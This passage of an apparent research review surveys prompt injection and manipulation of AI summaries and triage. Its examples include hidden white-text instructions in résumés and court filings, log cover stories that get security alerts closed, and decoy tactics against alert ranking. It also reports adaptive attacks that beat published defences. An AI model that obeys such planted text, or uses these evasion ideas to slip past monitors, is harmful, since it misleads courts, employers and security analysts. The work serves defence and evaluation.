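The false skills hidden in résumés resemble the cover stories in the log tests, and they may be more effective than hidden commands. Recruitment software often sorts a résumé into fields such as education and skills before scoring it, which may remove a command but keep a false skill. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

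Applicants were hiding keywords before employers began using language models. In the applicant-tracking data, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers think publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall. They estimate that the number of affected résumés in the applicant-matching product kept growing even as the share fell, because total applications increased.

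The study had no data on which applicants got interviews. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the applicants were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. If only about 1% of real applicants hide text, most who do will face few competitors using the same trick.

### Instructions hidden in court filings

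On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion in a Connecticut court. In tiny white text, he had hidden an instruction for any AI system that read the document to agree with it. According to Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, someone at the court noticed the filing's unusual amount of white space. Judge Walter Spader Jr. ordered Elliott to explain himself, but Elliott hid more messages in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing.

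Elliott said he was auditing the court because some of its orders were a single word and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He called the later messages a joke. The judge did not believe him, and *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes parts of the ruling that show why. Elliott could have addressed an AI reader in visible words, which the other side could then have answered. Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one party contacts the decision-maker without the other's knowledge. The audit defence has the same weakness as the honeypot defence, because an audit didn't require an instruction to side with Elliott.

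Elliott also told Koebler that it was hard to see what harm he could have done. If the court had no AI system, nothing would happen, and if it had one, the audit would reveal it. His argument leaves out the most worrying possibility, that an AI system follows the instruction and nobody notices.

The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling, but Spader still punished the attempt. Connecticut's court rule on AI requires people to verify what an AI tool produces. It does not cover corrupting what other people's tools read, so he relied on the court's general power to protect its proceedings. In his ruling of 6 August 2026, he withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott may still use AI to prepare his filings but must submit them on paper.

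Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a Brazilian case from May 2026 in which the court did use AI. Two lawyers hid an instruction telling the court's system not to challenge their documents. The system flagged the text before its model processed the filing, and the court fined the lawyers about US$16,000. Two cases are too few to estimate how often litigants try this, and both are known only because someone found the hidden text.

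### Fake reviews in Amazon's summaries

Fake reviews can influence an AI summary without hidden text or commands. In *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's summaries give fake reviews too much weight because these reviews resemble one another.

By their account, Amazon's software first finds keywords that many reviews mention and works out whether those reviews are positive about each one. A small language model then turns the results into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the keywords don't count, which may exclude a real buyer who describes an unusual experience. Someone paid to praise the product tends to list general merits, and fake reviews are also longer, so they have more chances to mention a keyword.

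Zhai and Ching could not tell for certain which reviews were fake, so they used three proxies. In an archive of older reviews, they counted a five-star review as fake if earlier research had linked both the product and the reviewer to review fraud. For current products, they assumed that fake reviews were less likely if Amazon itself sold the product, and more likely if the product had a grade of C or below from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of reviews.

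In the archive, 50.4% of the fake reviews shared a theme with other reviews, compared with 41.7% of the rest. This gap alone has a modest effect. If 30 of a product's 100 reviews are fake, about 15 fake and 29 genuine reviews would count towards the summary, so the fake share would rise from 30% of all reviews to 34% of those counted. The researchers obtained these percentages with their own clustering software, but Amazon's published keyword counts show a similar pattern.

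They then compared 16,921 products listed on Amazon in September 2025. To measure tone, they had a language model estimate the star rating each summary paragraph implied, and compared products with similar ratings on the same page of search results. They also looked at how sales ranks changed after Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023.

| Products | Tone of the summary | Sales rank after summaries began |
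|---|---|---|
| Sold by Amazon, compared with other sellers' products | About 0.07 stars lower | About 10% worse |
| Low RateBud grade, compared with other products | About 0.1 stars higher | About 20% better |

A 20% better rank would move a product from 10,000th to about 8,000th. The differences in tone are small, so a change of that size in sales rank is somewhat surprising. The experiment on willingness to buy doesn't explain it, because its summaries and reviews differed by much more than a tenth of a star.

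The best evidence that fake reviews cause the difference in tone comes from prices. Sellers usually refund the people they pay to buy and review a product, so fake reviews cost more for expensive goods. Among products priced above $100, Zhai and Ching found no difference in tone between Amazon's own products and those of other sellers. Expensive products differ from cheap ones in other ways too, but their theory predicts this result.

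The proxies are weaker. RateBud bases its grades partly on the content of reviews and the pattern of ratings, so it might give a product a low grade because its reviews look alike. If so, finding that low-graded products have similar reviews would be partly circular. Amazon chooses which products it sells, and its choices may differ from other sellers' in ways the researchers couldn't control for.

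The sales result is the least certain. The two groups' ranks did not diverge significantly before August 2023, but any other change that helped outside sellers around that time could have contributed. The researchers also chose products from search results two years later. Products whose sales had collapsed would probably have dropped out of those results, and if this happened more often to outside sellers, the remaining products would make that group look more successful than it was.

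The study does not show that sellers were trying to influence the summaries. They may have bought fake reviews to persuade shoppers and raise their ratings, with the more favourable summary as a side effect. Zhai and Ching warn that improving the accuracy of the current method would worsen the bias, because the software would better detect the themes that fake reviews share.

### False headlines without an attacker

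Apple's notification summaries misled people even though nobody had tampered with the news. In December 2024, the BBC complained that an iPhone summary of its alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health-insurance executive, had shot himself. Before the final of the darts world championship had taken place, another summary said that Luke Littler had won the title. The summaries appeared under the BBC's name, so readers could easily have blamed its journalists.

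In January 2025, Apple turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a software update and put other apps' summaries in italics to distinguish them from ordinary notifications.

People noticed the false headlines fairly quickly because they concerned public events, and the BBC could compare the summaries with its own stories. But a summary of a company's security logs may have only one reader, who hasn't seen the logs. Frequent errors also help attackers avoid detection, because an analyst who has seen an assistant make many innocent mistakes may assume a planted falsehood is another one and never look for the person who planted it.

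### What counts from the field leave out

Most of these investigations did not observe the decisions people made. Microsoft didn't record what people bought, and Zhang and colleagues didn't know whom employers hired. Zhai and Ching had sales ranks but couldn't see whether a shopper had read the summary. To measure harm, an organisation would at least need to record the AI output that an operator saw and the decision that followed. A company that found it had been deceived might also prefer not to publish that finding.

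The known cases probably overrepresent clumsy or unsuccessful attempts, because successful concealment is particularly hard to find. Lin found papers with recognisable phrases, and someone at the Connecticut court noticed odd gaps on a page. An intruder who gets a security operations centre to close an alert removes the main reason for anyone to look at the log again. The planted text may still be in the log, but someone has to suspect an intrusion before searching for it.

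Commercial manipulation is easier to trace because the content has to identify who benefits, such as the company a link promotes or the applicant named on a résumé. An intruder who wants an alert closed doesn't have to identify anyone. A search for requests to remember a trusted brand would also miss text that tells an assistant to ignore an attack. Microsoft's finding that every case involved a legitimate business therefore doesn't show that hostile groups avoid memory poisoning.

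Some companies have said they have seen no attacks, as Google did about hidden text in Gemini's email summaries. These statements have a similar limit. Whether one is strong evidence depends on what the company searched for and whether its search could have found a successful attack.

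## Studies of how operators handle alerts at work

A company that could find every piece of planted text in its records would still need to know how its analysts handle alerts. Researchers have interviewed analysts, surveyed security operations center (SOC) staff, tested analysts on real cases and examined years of stored alerts. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary alert overload rather than deliberate manipulation.

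### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 analysts, engineers and managers from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's interview remark rather than a measured rate. The analyst said that 99% of their SOC's alarms were false positives but that staff still had to look at them.

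The interviewees used "false positive" both for false alarms, in which the tool reports something that didn't happen, and for benign triggers, in which it correctly detects activity that has a legitimate explanation. A benign trigger might be an alarm about an outdated version of Java that a company has knowingly kept. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

A more accurate detector wouldn't remove benign triggers, because the detection is already correct. Analysts dismiss these alerts because they know, or think they know, why the activity happened. An attacker can exploit this by planting a cover story in a log, which supplies the same kind of innocent explanation that analysts use to dismiss alerts every day.

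### How analysts decide what to skip

The interviewees relied mainly on their knowledge of the network and the business to judge alarms. In one case, analysts investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. In another, they investigated a burst of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told them or the networking team, which sat next to them, about the tool.

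Analysts also paid less attention to some alarms because of where they came from. They respected alarms that combined evidence from several sources, especially when they had written the rules themselves, but had little respect for commercial tools that raised alarms without explanation. In the survey, 58% said they used their awareness of normal network activity to process alerts, and 47% said they used the severity rating. A tampered severity score would therefore influence some analysts more than others.

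Incentives can push analysts to report too much or too little. Analysts at outsourced security operations centers (SOCs) said they raised too many alarms with customers because they feared fines or looking incompetent. But some SOCs judge staff by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals.

The sample was small, and managers helped recruit it. Some employers reviewed the survey questions beforehand, and one SOC had its staff interviewed together, which may have discouraged criticism. Only two of the 20 survey participants used machine-learning tools, so the study mostly covers analysts who worked without AI triage.

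### Correct decisions with wrong explanations

Analysts can reliably report which alarms annoy them and what their employer's rules are, but they don't know how many attacks they have missed. They may also be wrong about why an alarm occurred, even when they handle it correctly.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases drawn from their own workplace. The analysts had to decide whether each alarm indicated a real security problem and explain why in their own words. They made the right decision in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. At least 44% of answers therefore combined a correct decision with a wrong or imprecise explanation. Neither expertise nor confidence reliably predicted who would explain the cases correctly.

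The study tested whether analysts understood the alarms, not whether they could remember how they reached a decision, so it doesn't prove that the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed misdescribed their reasoning. It does suggest that a SOC shouldn't treat a plausible written justification as proof that an analyst has found the cause. None of the six cases involved an attacker trying to mislead the analyst. The study had only 12 participants, all from one SOC, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere.

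### How SOC staff use AI

AI tools are now much more common. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on the tenth annual survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which 444 security staff answered. It found that 79% used AI or machine learning, but only 36% said it was a defined part of their security operations centre's work. The other 43% used it without a defined workflow, so their employers may not know which decisions depended on an AI summary or what the analyst checked.

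Crowley warns that SOCs may receive confident, well-formatted output that nobody has the expertise to challenge. The concern is reasonable, but the survey asked about AI use and did not measure how often people accepted wrong output. Respondents also could not have reported accepting a false summary if they hadn't noticed it was false.

### Where the alert figures come from

Articles about alert fatigue often begin with an alarming number of alerts per day, and many of these numbers come from companies that sell a remedy. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams. Organisations in the survey averaged 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them.

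Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), another vendor survey, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000. The largest organisations raise the mean, so an "average" figure may be ten times what a typical SOC receives.

The 37% figure is also hard to take literally. The organisations in the Crogl survey had an average of seven people managing alerts. If they investigated 37% of 4,330 alerts, each person would have handled about 229 a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Prophet Security's respondents gave a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation, so "investigated" in the Crogl survey must include quick glances or automated checks.

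Other figures are second-hand. Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Fuse*, cite another work for their statement that a typical SOC may get over 17,000 alerts a week, more than 51% of them false positives. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, credits SANS's 2025 survey for the finding that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace. The abstract adds, without crediting the survey, that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. The SANS Institute's summary of the paper attributes both claims to the survey and broadens the second to nearly half of all alerts. TandemTrace sponsored Fuchs's paper.

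The same summary states that 4,500 alerts a day would require nearly 94 analysts. That follows from 10 minutes per alert, which adds up to 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour shifts. But the estimate assumes that a person reads every alert separately, although one incident can produce hundreds of alerts that an analyst would review together.

Estimates of wasted time conflict too. Bitdefender's *Every Hour SOCs Run, 15 Minutes Are Wasted on False Positives* puts it at a quarter of an analyst's time, whereas the SANS Institute's summary puts it at 80% to 90%. The May 2026 survey of alert screening by Ndichu and colleagues reviews research systematically, but it also relies on industry reports to describe the burden on SOCs, and citing those reports doesn't make their numbers more reliable.

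### Four years of records from one SOC

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, avoided these problems by analysing stored records of 115 million alerts that a US supercomputing centre's network monitoring tool produced between 2018 and 2022. The site's nine-member security operations centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only about 0.01% of alerts there were linked to true attacks.

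Yang and colleagues counted 49% of the alerts as benign triggers and at least 27% as failed attack attempts. The false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on the definition. It is 99.99% if every alert not linked to a successful attack counts as a false positive, but at most 24% if benign triggers and failed attempts are not counted as false positives. Two SOCs could report these different rates from identical records, so a rate given without its definition is of little use for judging a tool.

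Alert counts also exaggerate the number of decisions, because one intrusion can produce many similar alerts. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a server through a misconfigured database and used the server to scan and attack other machines. The monitoring tool produced about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 came from repeated attempts to log in to websites. An analyst who understood one of those 1,069 could have dealt with all of them. The SOC blocked the server and opened a ticket.

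Four of the 11 successful attacks during the period were undetectable from the network alerts, however closely analysts watched them. The centre deliberately lets outside researchers connect to parts of its network, which makes hostile traffic harder to distinguish, and the records exclude alerts from individual computers. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what happens at an ordinary company.

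### Ranking alerts by risk

If most alerts are harmless, analysts need a good way to choose which to read first. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that requires no language model and scores each alert partly by what else is happening on the same machine. The score rises with the alert's severity rating, the number of alerts around the same time and the variety of those alerts. It also rises if that kind of alert is rare or occurs at irregular intervals. On average, the variety of alerts had the most weight.

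The researchers used eight datasets. For each, they set the weights using the other seven, so that they didn't tune the method on its own test. The combined score had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. In the two datasets with the smallest share of true alerts, reading only the top 10% would have given these results:

| Total alerts | True alerts | True alerts in the top 10%, ranked by severity | True alerts in the top 10%, ranked by combined score |
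|---|---|---|---|
| 9,186 | 44 | 28.6 | 43 |
| 1,819 | 51 | 7.7 | 50 |

An analyst would have had 90% fewer alerts to read and would have missed one true alert in each dataset. But both datasets came from test networks with simulated users and attacks.

Only one of the eight contained a real organisation's activity. It covered 44 servers at a business software company over nearly six days and included 15,060 alerts. The combined score separated true from false alerts almost perfectly, while severity did no better than chance. But all 1,866 true alerts came from an attack the researchers staged, so the study can't show how many real incidents the method would catch. Some companies that use risk-based alerting have reported large reductions in alerts, including one of 80%, but a lower count doesn't show whether they missed any attacks.

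Analysts also have to wait for the best version's scores, for example half an hour, because it uses alerts that arrive after the one it is scoring. A version that used only earlier alerts had an average AUC of 0.75, barely better than severity.

An attacker who knew how risk-based alerting works could space out the steps of an intrusion or launch a noisy attack elsewhere as a decoy. Uetz and colleagues argue that spacing is difficult because one step often triggers several rules, and that a decoy would work equally well without risk-based alerting. The second argument is doubtful because the method ranks machines with many varied alerts higher, so a decoy could fill the top of the list and push the real intrusion below the point where analysts stop. The decoy would get no such priority if analysts read alerts in order of arrival. The study didn't test either tactic or include any analysts,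 so the method's effect on analysts' fatigue is also unknown.

### Justified and harmful dismissals

Hospitals face a similar problem when doctors override drug warnings from a prescribing system. An override can be reasonable. For example, a doctor may dismiss an interaction warning because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, which is the medical equivalent of a benign trigger. Dismissing a warning about a serious allergy that the doctor had overlooked would be harmful.

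Hospitals can often distinguish justified overrides of warnings from unjustified ones because a patient's record shows the warning, the prescription and what happened afterwards. Suppose doctors on two wards each override 90 of 100 warnings. If reviewers find that 88 overrides were justified on one ward and 60 on the other, the wards have the same override rate but very different safety problems. The first ward needs fewer pointless warnings, while staff on the second need to find out why doctors dismissed 30 warnings they should have heeded.

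This is harder for a SOC because nothing visible may happen after an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert. Yang and colleagues could link alerts to attacks because the supercomputing centre had kept detailed reports of known break-ins, but those reports exclude intrusions that nobody discovered.

### Flooded inboxes and the Target breach

Attackers can exploit limited attention without AI. In email bombing, a fraudster signs a victim up for large numbers of mailing lists so that a bank's genuine notice about a fraudulent payment arrives among thousands of unwanted messages. The victim may not see it in time to stop the payment. Huang and Zhu model the same tactic against industrial operators as informational denial of service.

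People can also ignore a true alert when nobody has deliberately flooded them with alerts. In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card details. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a $1.6 million security tool detected the malware and raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically.

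The case involved no AI summary, ranking or triage agent. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but this has not been established. The case shows that detecting an attack and escalating it to a second team may not be enough to stop it.

### What changes when software dismisses alerts first

At Target, two teams had a chance to act on the alarm. When an AI system closes an alert before anyone reads it, no one may ever review it. But closing harmless alerts also gives analysts more time for the rest.

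A hypothetical example shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose overloaded analysts catch 60% of attacks. With AI triage, the system wrongly closes alerts for 10% of attacks, but analysts catch 90% of the rest, or 81% overall (0.9 × 0.9). If an attacker can get the system to close alerts for half of the attacks, analysts catch only 45% (0.5 × 0.9), which is worse than having no AI triage. The same product could therefore improve ordinary security and still help an attacker who knows how to manipulate it.

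A SOC may not notice the difference in its statistics. Suppose it receives 1,000 alerts and analysts review 300, so 70% go unreviewed. If an AI system first closes 650 of the 1,000, analysts can review 300 of the remaining 350. A manager who counts only the alerts left in the queue would report that the unreviewed share fell from 70% to 14%, although analysts still haven't looked at 700 of the 1,000. The most common measure in Crowley's survey, the number of incidents handled, wouldn't reveal a wrongly closed alert either.

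Analysts can still discover an attack in other ways. In the same survey, 77% of respondents said that user reports trigger a response, and 63% said that evidence found while actively searching for threats does. But user reports may not remain independent of AI triage, since Microsoft's agent already closes some of the phishing reports that employees submit.

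## Tests of countermeasures

A security operations center can try to keep planted text from changing the AI output, help analysts judge that output, or arrange the work so that one bad output can't determine the outcome of a case. Tests of models protected against planted text rarely include people, while tests of warnings and prompts shown to people mostly use volunteers doing tasks that aren't part of their jobs.

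### Separating instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that developers fixed this by setting the command's structure before inserting the user's text, so the text could never become part of the command. Natural language has no grammar that marks where an instruction ends and data begins, so developers of LLM systems label untrusted text, train models to ignore commands inside it, or use a second model to screen it.

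Developers usually test these defences against a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, building each new batch of texts on the most successful earlier ones. For most of these defences, the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

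Some of those defences were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers rather than to protect against planted text, but defences against planted text did just as badly. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, much like the labelled fields in the log tests, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks on AI agents with these defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, whereas an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

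Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model, to find out whether a defence works at all. An intruder who writes a few log entries and never sees the verdict is much weaker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested attackers who could see only the outcome of each attempt. Averaged across defences on one small model, the best fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive ones 41.8%. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones. A buyer should therefore treat a vendor's score against a fixed list of attacks as a best case.

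Defences for AI agents that browse the web and read pages as images are still inconsistently tested against attacks tailored to them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that one team tested its defence against a single fixed instruction aimed at it, and that another didn't consider such attacks.

Repeated attempts also help attackers. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, which show attackers succeeding in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The reported rates are lower, as would be expected if a system that resists a text once tends to resist similar ones. But 63% is still far too high if there is no other defence.

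*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which an adaptive, automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets, with more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter doesn't protect summaries in the same way, because it can search an answer for a known password but has no equivalent to search for in a summary that describes an intrusion as routine maintenance.

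Some products combine screening with a warning. Google says that when Gemini in Workspace detects malicious content, it warns the user and may exclude the suspicious part or refuse to use any of the content. Google gives no success rates. An attacker who can't slant a summary might still be able to prevent one by planting obviously malicious content that triggers a refusal.

### Making a verdict checkable

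An assistant can show the source of each claim beside it, so an analyst sees that "approved maintenance" came from a command the suspect typed. Pandey and Bhujang propose that any benign judgement must cite specific fields. Ordinary software could then reject a benign judgement that cites nothing or cites a field that doesn't exist.

The software couldn't easily check whether the field supports the verdict, and a cover story also gives the model a real field to cite. The rule would be stronger if a benign verdict required at least one source that the suspect couldn't have written, such as the company's own record of approved changes. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use properties attackers can't easily manipulate, such as provenance.

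Provenance labels can be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most labelling schemes label whatever the user enters as trusted, so text that someone tricks a user into pasting is too. The summary buttons that Microsoft found exploit the same assumption.

For extra information to help, people also have to use it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made a diagnosis, tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' second attempts often failed to improve or got worse, and showing them the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The study's estimates are too imprecise to establish the size of the effect, with one confidence interval running from about 6 to nearly 6,000. Links have a related problem, because people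 in the search experiments opened fewer results when an AI answer appeared above them, and citations raised their trust even when the citations were wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, participants had to decide before seeing its advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

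| Result | No AI | Immediate advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with wrong advice about the ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

On questions where the AI gave wrong advice, the forcing designs recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing it, but people still did much better without any AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the advice works better than a short wait.

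Accuracy across all questions rose by only about 1 point. The advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. The shortfall suggests that participants also rejected some good advice. This trade-off would be worse in a workplace where attacks are rare, since operators would risk rejecting good advice in every ordinary case. It may still be worthwhile if missing one attack does far more harm than many small mistakes.

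Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to do worst on wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted most. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing raised the share of fully correct answers after wrong advice from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient, so whether the benefit was uneven depends on the measure.

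A 30-second wait on each of 300 alerts would add two and a half hours. Deciding before seeing the AI summary could take far longer in a security operations center, because the analyst would have to read the raw logs that the summary was meant to replace. The method suits radiologists better, since they can judge the image before seeing the AI rating.

Newer studies give mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI system's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought "what if" questions were more helpful, but those worked less well. Asking both kinds may have been no better or even harmful. A SOC that chose between such designs by polling its analysts might therefore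 pick a less effective one.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can increase automation bias in some settings.

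### Warnings

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) found that warnings reduced the influence of biased search rankings. Without a warning, biased results increased support for the favoured candidate by 39.0%. An alert about the bias cut this to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert cut it to 13.8%. Participants who saw alerts spent more time on lower-ranked results, so one drawback was extra reading. Only alternating the results, so that neither candidate dominated the top, removed the effect. The alerts also depended on someone knowing that the ranking was biased, and a SOC doesn't know this during a successful attack.

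Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a separate system that detects manipulation. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI assistant that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or inserted unrequested content. The system monitored each conversation and, for some participants, displayed a warning when it detected such behaviour. Others got a briefing about these tactics beforehand. Half of each group also had to write a response.

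| Group | Followed the steered recommendation |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a written exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning and a required written reply | 63.0% |

Only the simple warning made a statistically significant difference. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that was worse and more expensive than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got the simple warning. But each group had only about 30 people, so the study doesn't show that briefings are useless or that requiring a reply weakens a warning. Both briefing groups followed the recommendation about 12 percentage points less often than the unprotected group, and a larger study might confirm that difference.

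The warnings changed what people did but did not make them more likely to report manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% flagged none. An organisation that judged warnings by how many reports staff made could therefore discard an effective one.

The detector agreed with the researchers' script on 92% of the replies they used to choose it, but on only about 80% during the experiment. In a workplace, some warnings would be false and operators would gradually start to ignore them, as they do with other alarms. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also note that a monitor that changes people's choices without their noticing could itself become a tool for manipulation, and call for independent audits.

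Changing the form of the AI output may take less time than adding a warning. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI system led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged something about the case, people's decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI. This is encouraging for assistants that report facts rather than recommend closing a case. However, people may also make less use of a correct flag than of a correct recommendation.

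### Training

Briefing people before a task tests training on a small scale, and the results above leave the value of training uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. In the aircraft experiment, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than those with the least, which is another reason to be cautious about training.

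Training seems more promising when it gives operators a specific task, such as checking who wrote the evidence behind a benign verdict. Telling them to be sceptical is less useful because they have to trust most outputs to get through the queue.

### Limiting what AI can do alone

An organisation can also assume that some attacks will deceive the model and limit the actions it can then take. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, software that checks each action an AI agent tries to take against a set of rules. The agent used a small open model to do banking, messaging and office tasks, and the researchers planted instructions in the material it read. On average, the attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it.

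Narisetty and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which uses a language model to write and update its rules. The new text disguised the harmful action as an approved step so that Progent would change the rules. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard one, so it was probably weak. They suggest that the disguise also made the agent less likely to act. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, and describe their results as preliminary.

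With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a model. In the office tasks, attacks never succeeded even without Progent, so its rules had no successful attacks to prevent, yet they cut the share of tasks completed from 56.3% to 28.5%.

For SOCs, the more serious limitation is that these rules control actions and, as Narisetty and colleagues state, do nothing about a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary. A rule can stop an assistant from closing a high-severity case, but the analyst who then opens the case may read in the summary that it is harmless. Limits on closure are still useful because they keep the case in the queue, as they did in Canale's simulation, but they also give analysts more work. If a rule sent back 65 of the 650 alerts that an AI system would have closed,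 analysts who already reviewed 300 would have 22% more to review.

### Rechecking dismissed cases at random

Random rechecks don't depend on recognising an attack in advance. Suppose a SOC chooses 2% of dismissed alerts at random and an analyst who checks one always recognises an attack. A single suppressed alert has a 98% chance of escaping. If an attacker suppresses n alerts, and the SOC selects each one independently, the chance of finding at least one is

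1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The chance of catching an attacker at least once reaches 50% at 35 suppressions, since 0.98³⁵ is about 0.49. An attacker will probably be caught if the attack needs dozens of suppressions, but probably not if it needs only one.

The next table shows how the result changes with the sampling rate and the reliability of the checks. The workload is based on an assumed 650 dismissed alerts a day and 45 minutes per check, the median time for a thorough investigation in Prophet Security's survey.

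| Share rechecked | Attacks a check recognises | Suppressions for a 50% chance of detection | Suppressions for a 90% chance | Hours of work a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 35 | 114 | 10 |
| 2% | 60% | 58 | 191 | 10 |
| 5% | 100% | 14 | 45 | 24 |
| 10% | 100% | 7 | 22 | 49 |

A SOC could make better use of the same ten hours by more often rechecking dismissals that relied mainly on text an outsider could have written. Suppose 65 of the 650 dismissals were of this kind. If analysts checked ten of those and three of the remaining 585 each day, an alert hidden by planted text would have a 15% chance of being rechecked, and the chance of detection would pass 50% at the fifth suppressed alert. But if an attacker found another way to get an alert dismissed, that alert would have only a 0.5% chance of being rechecked.

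The analyst who rechecks a dismissed alert should start from the logs, because the assistant's summary may repeat the error that got the alert dismissed. The choice of which alerts to recheck also has to be unpredictable. The same method works for alerts near the bottom of a ranking. Besides catching attacks, the rechecks would give the SOC an estimate of how often its AI system wrongly dismisses alerts, which it can't get from the queue.

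### A second reader

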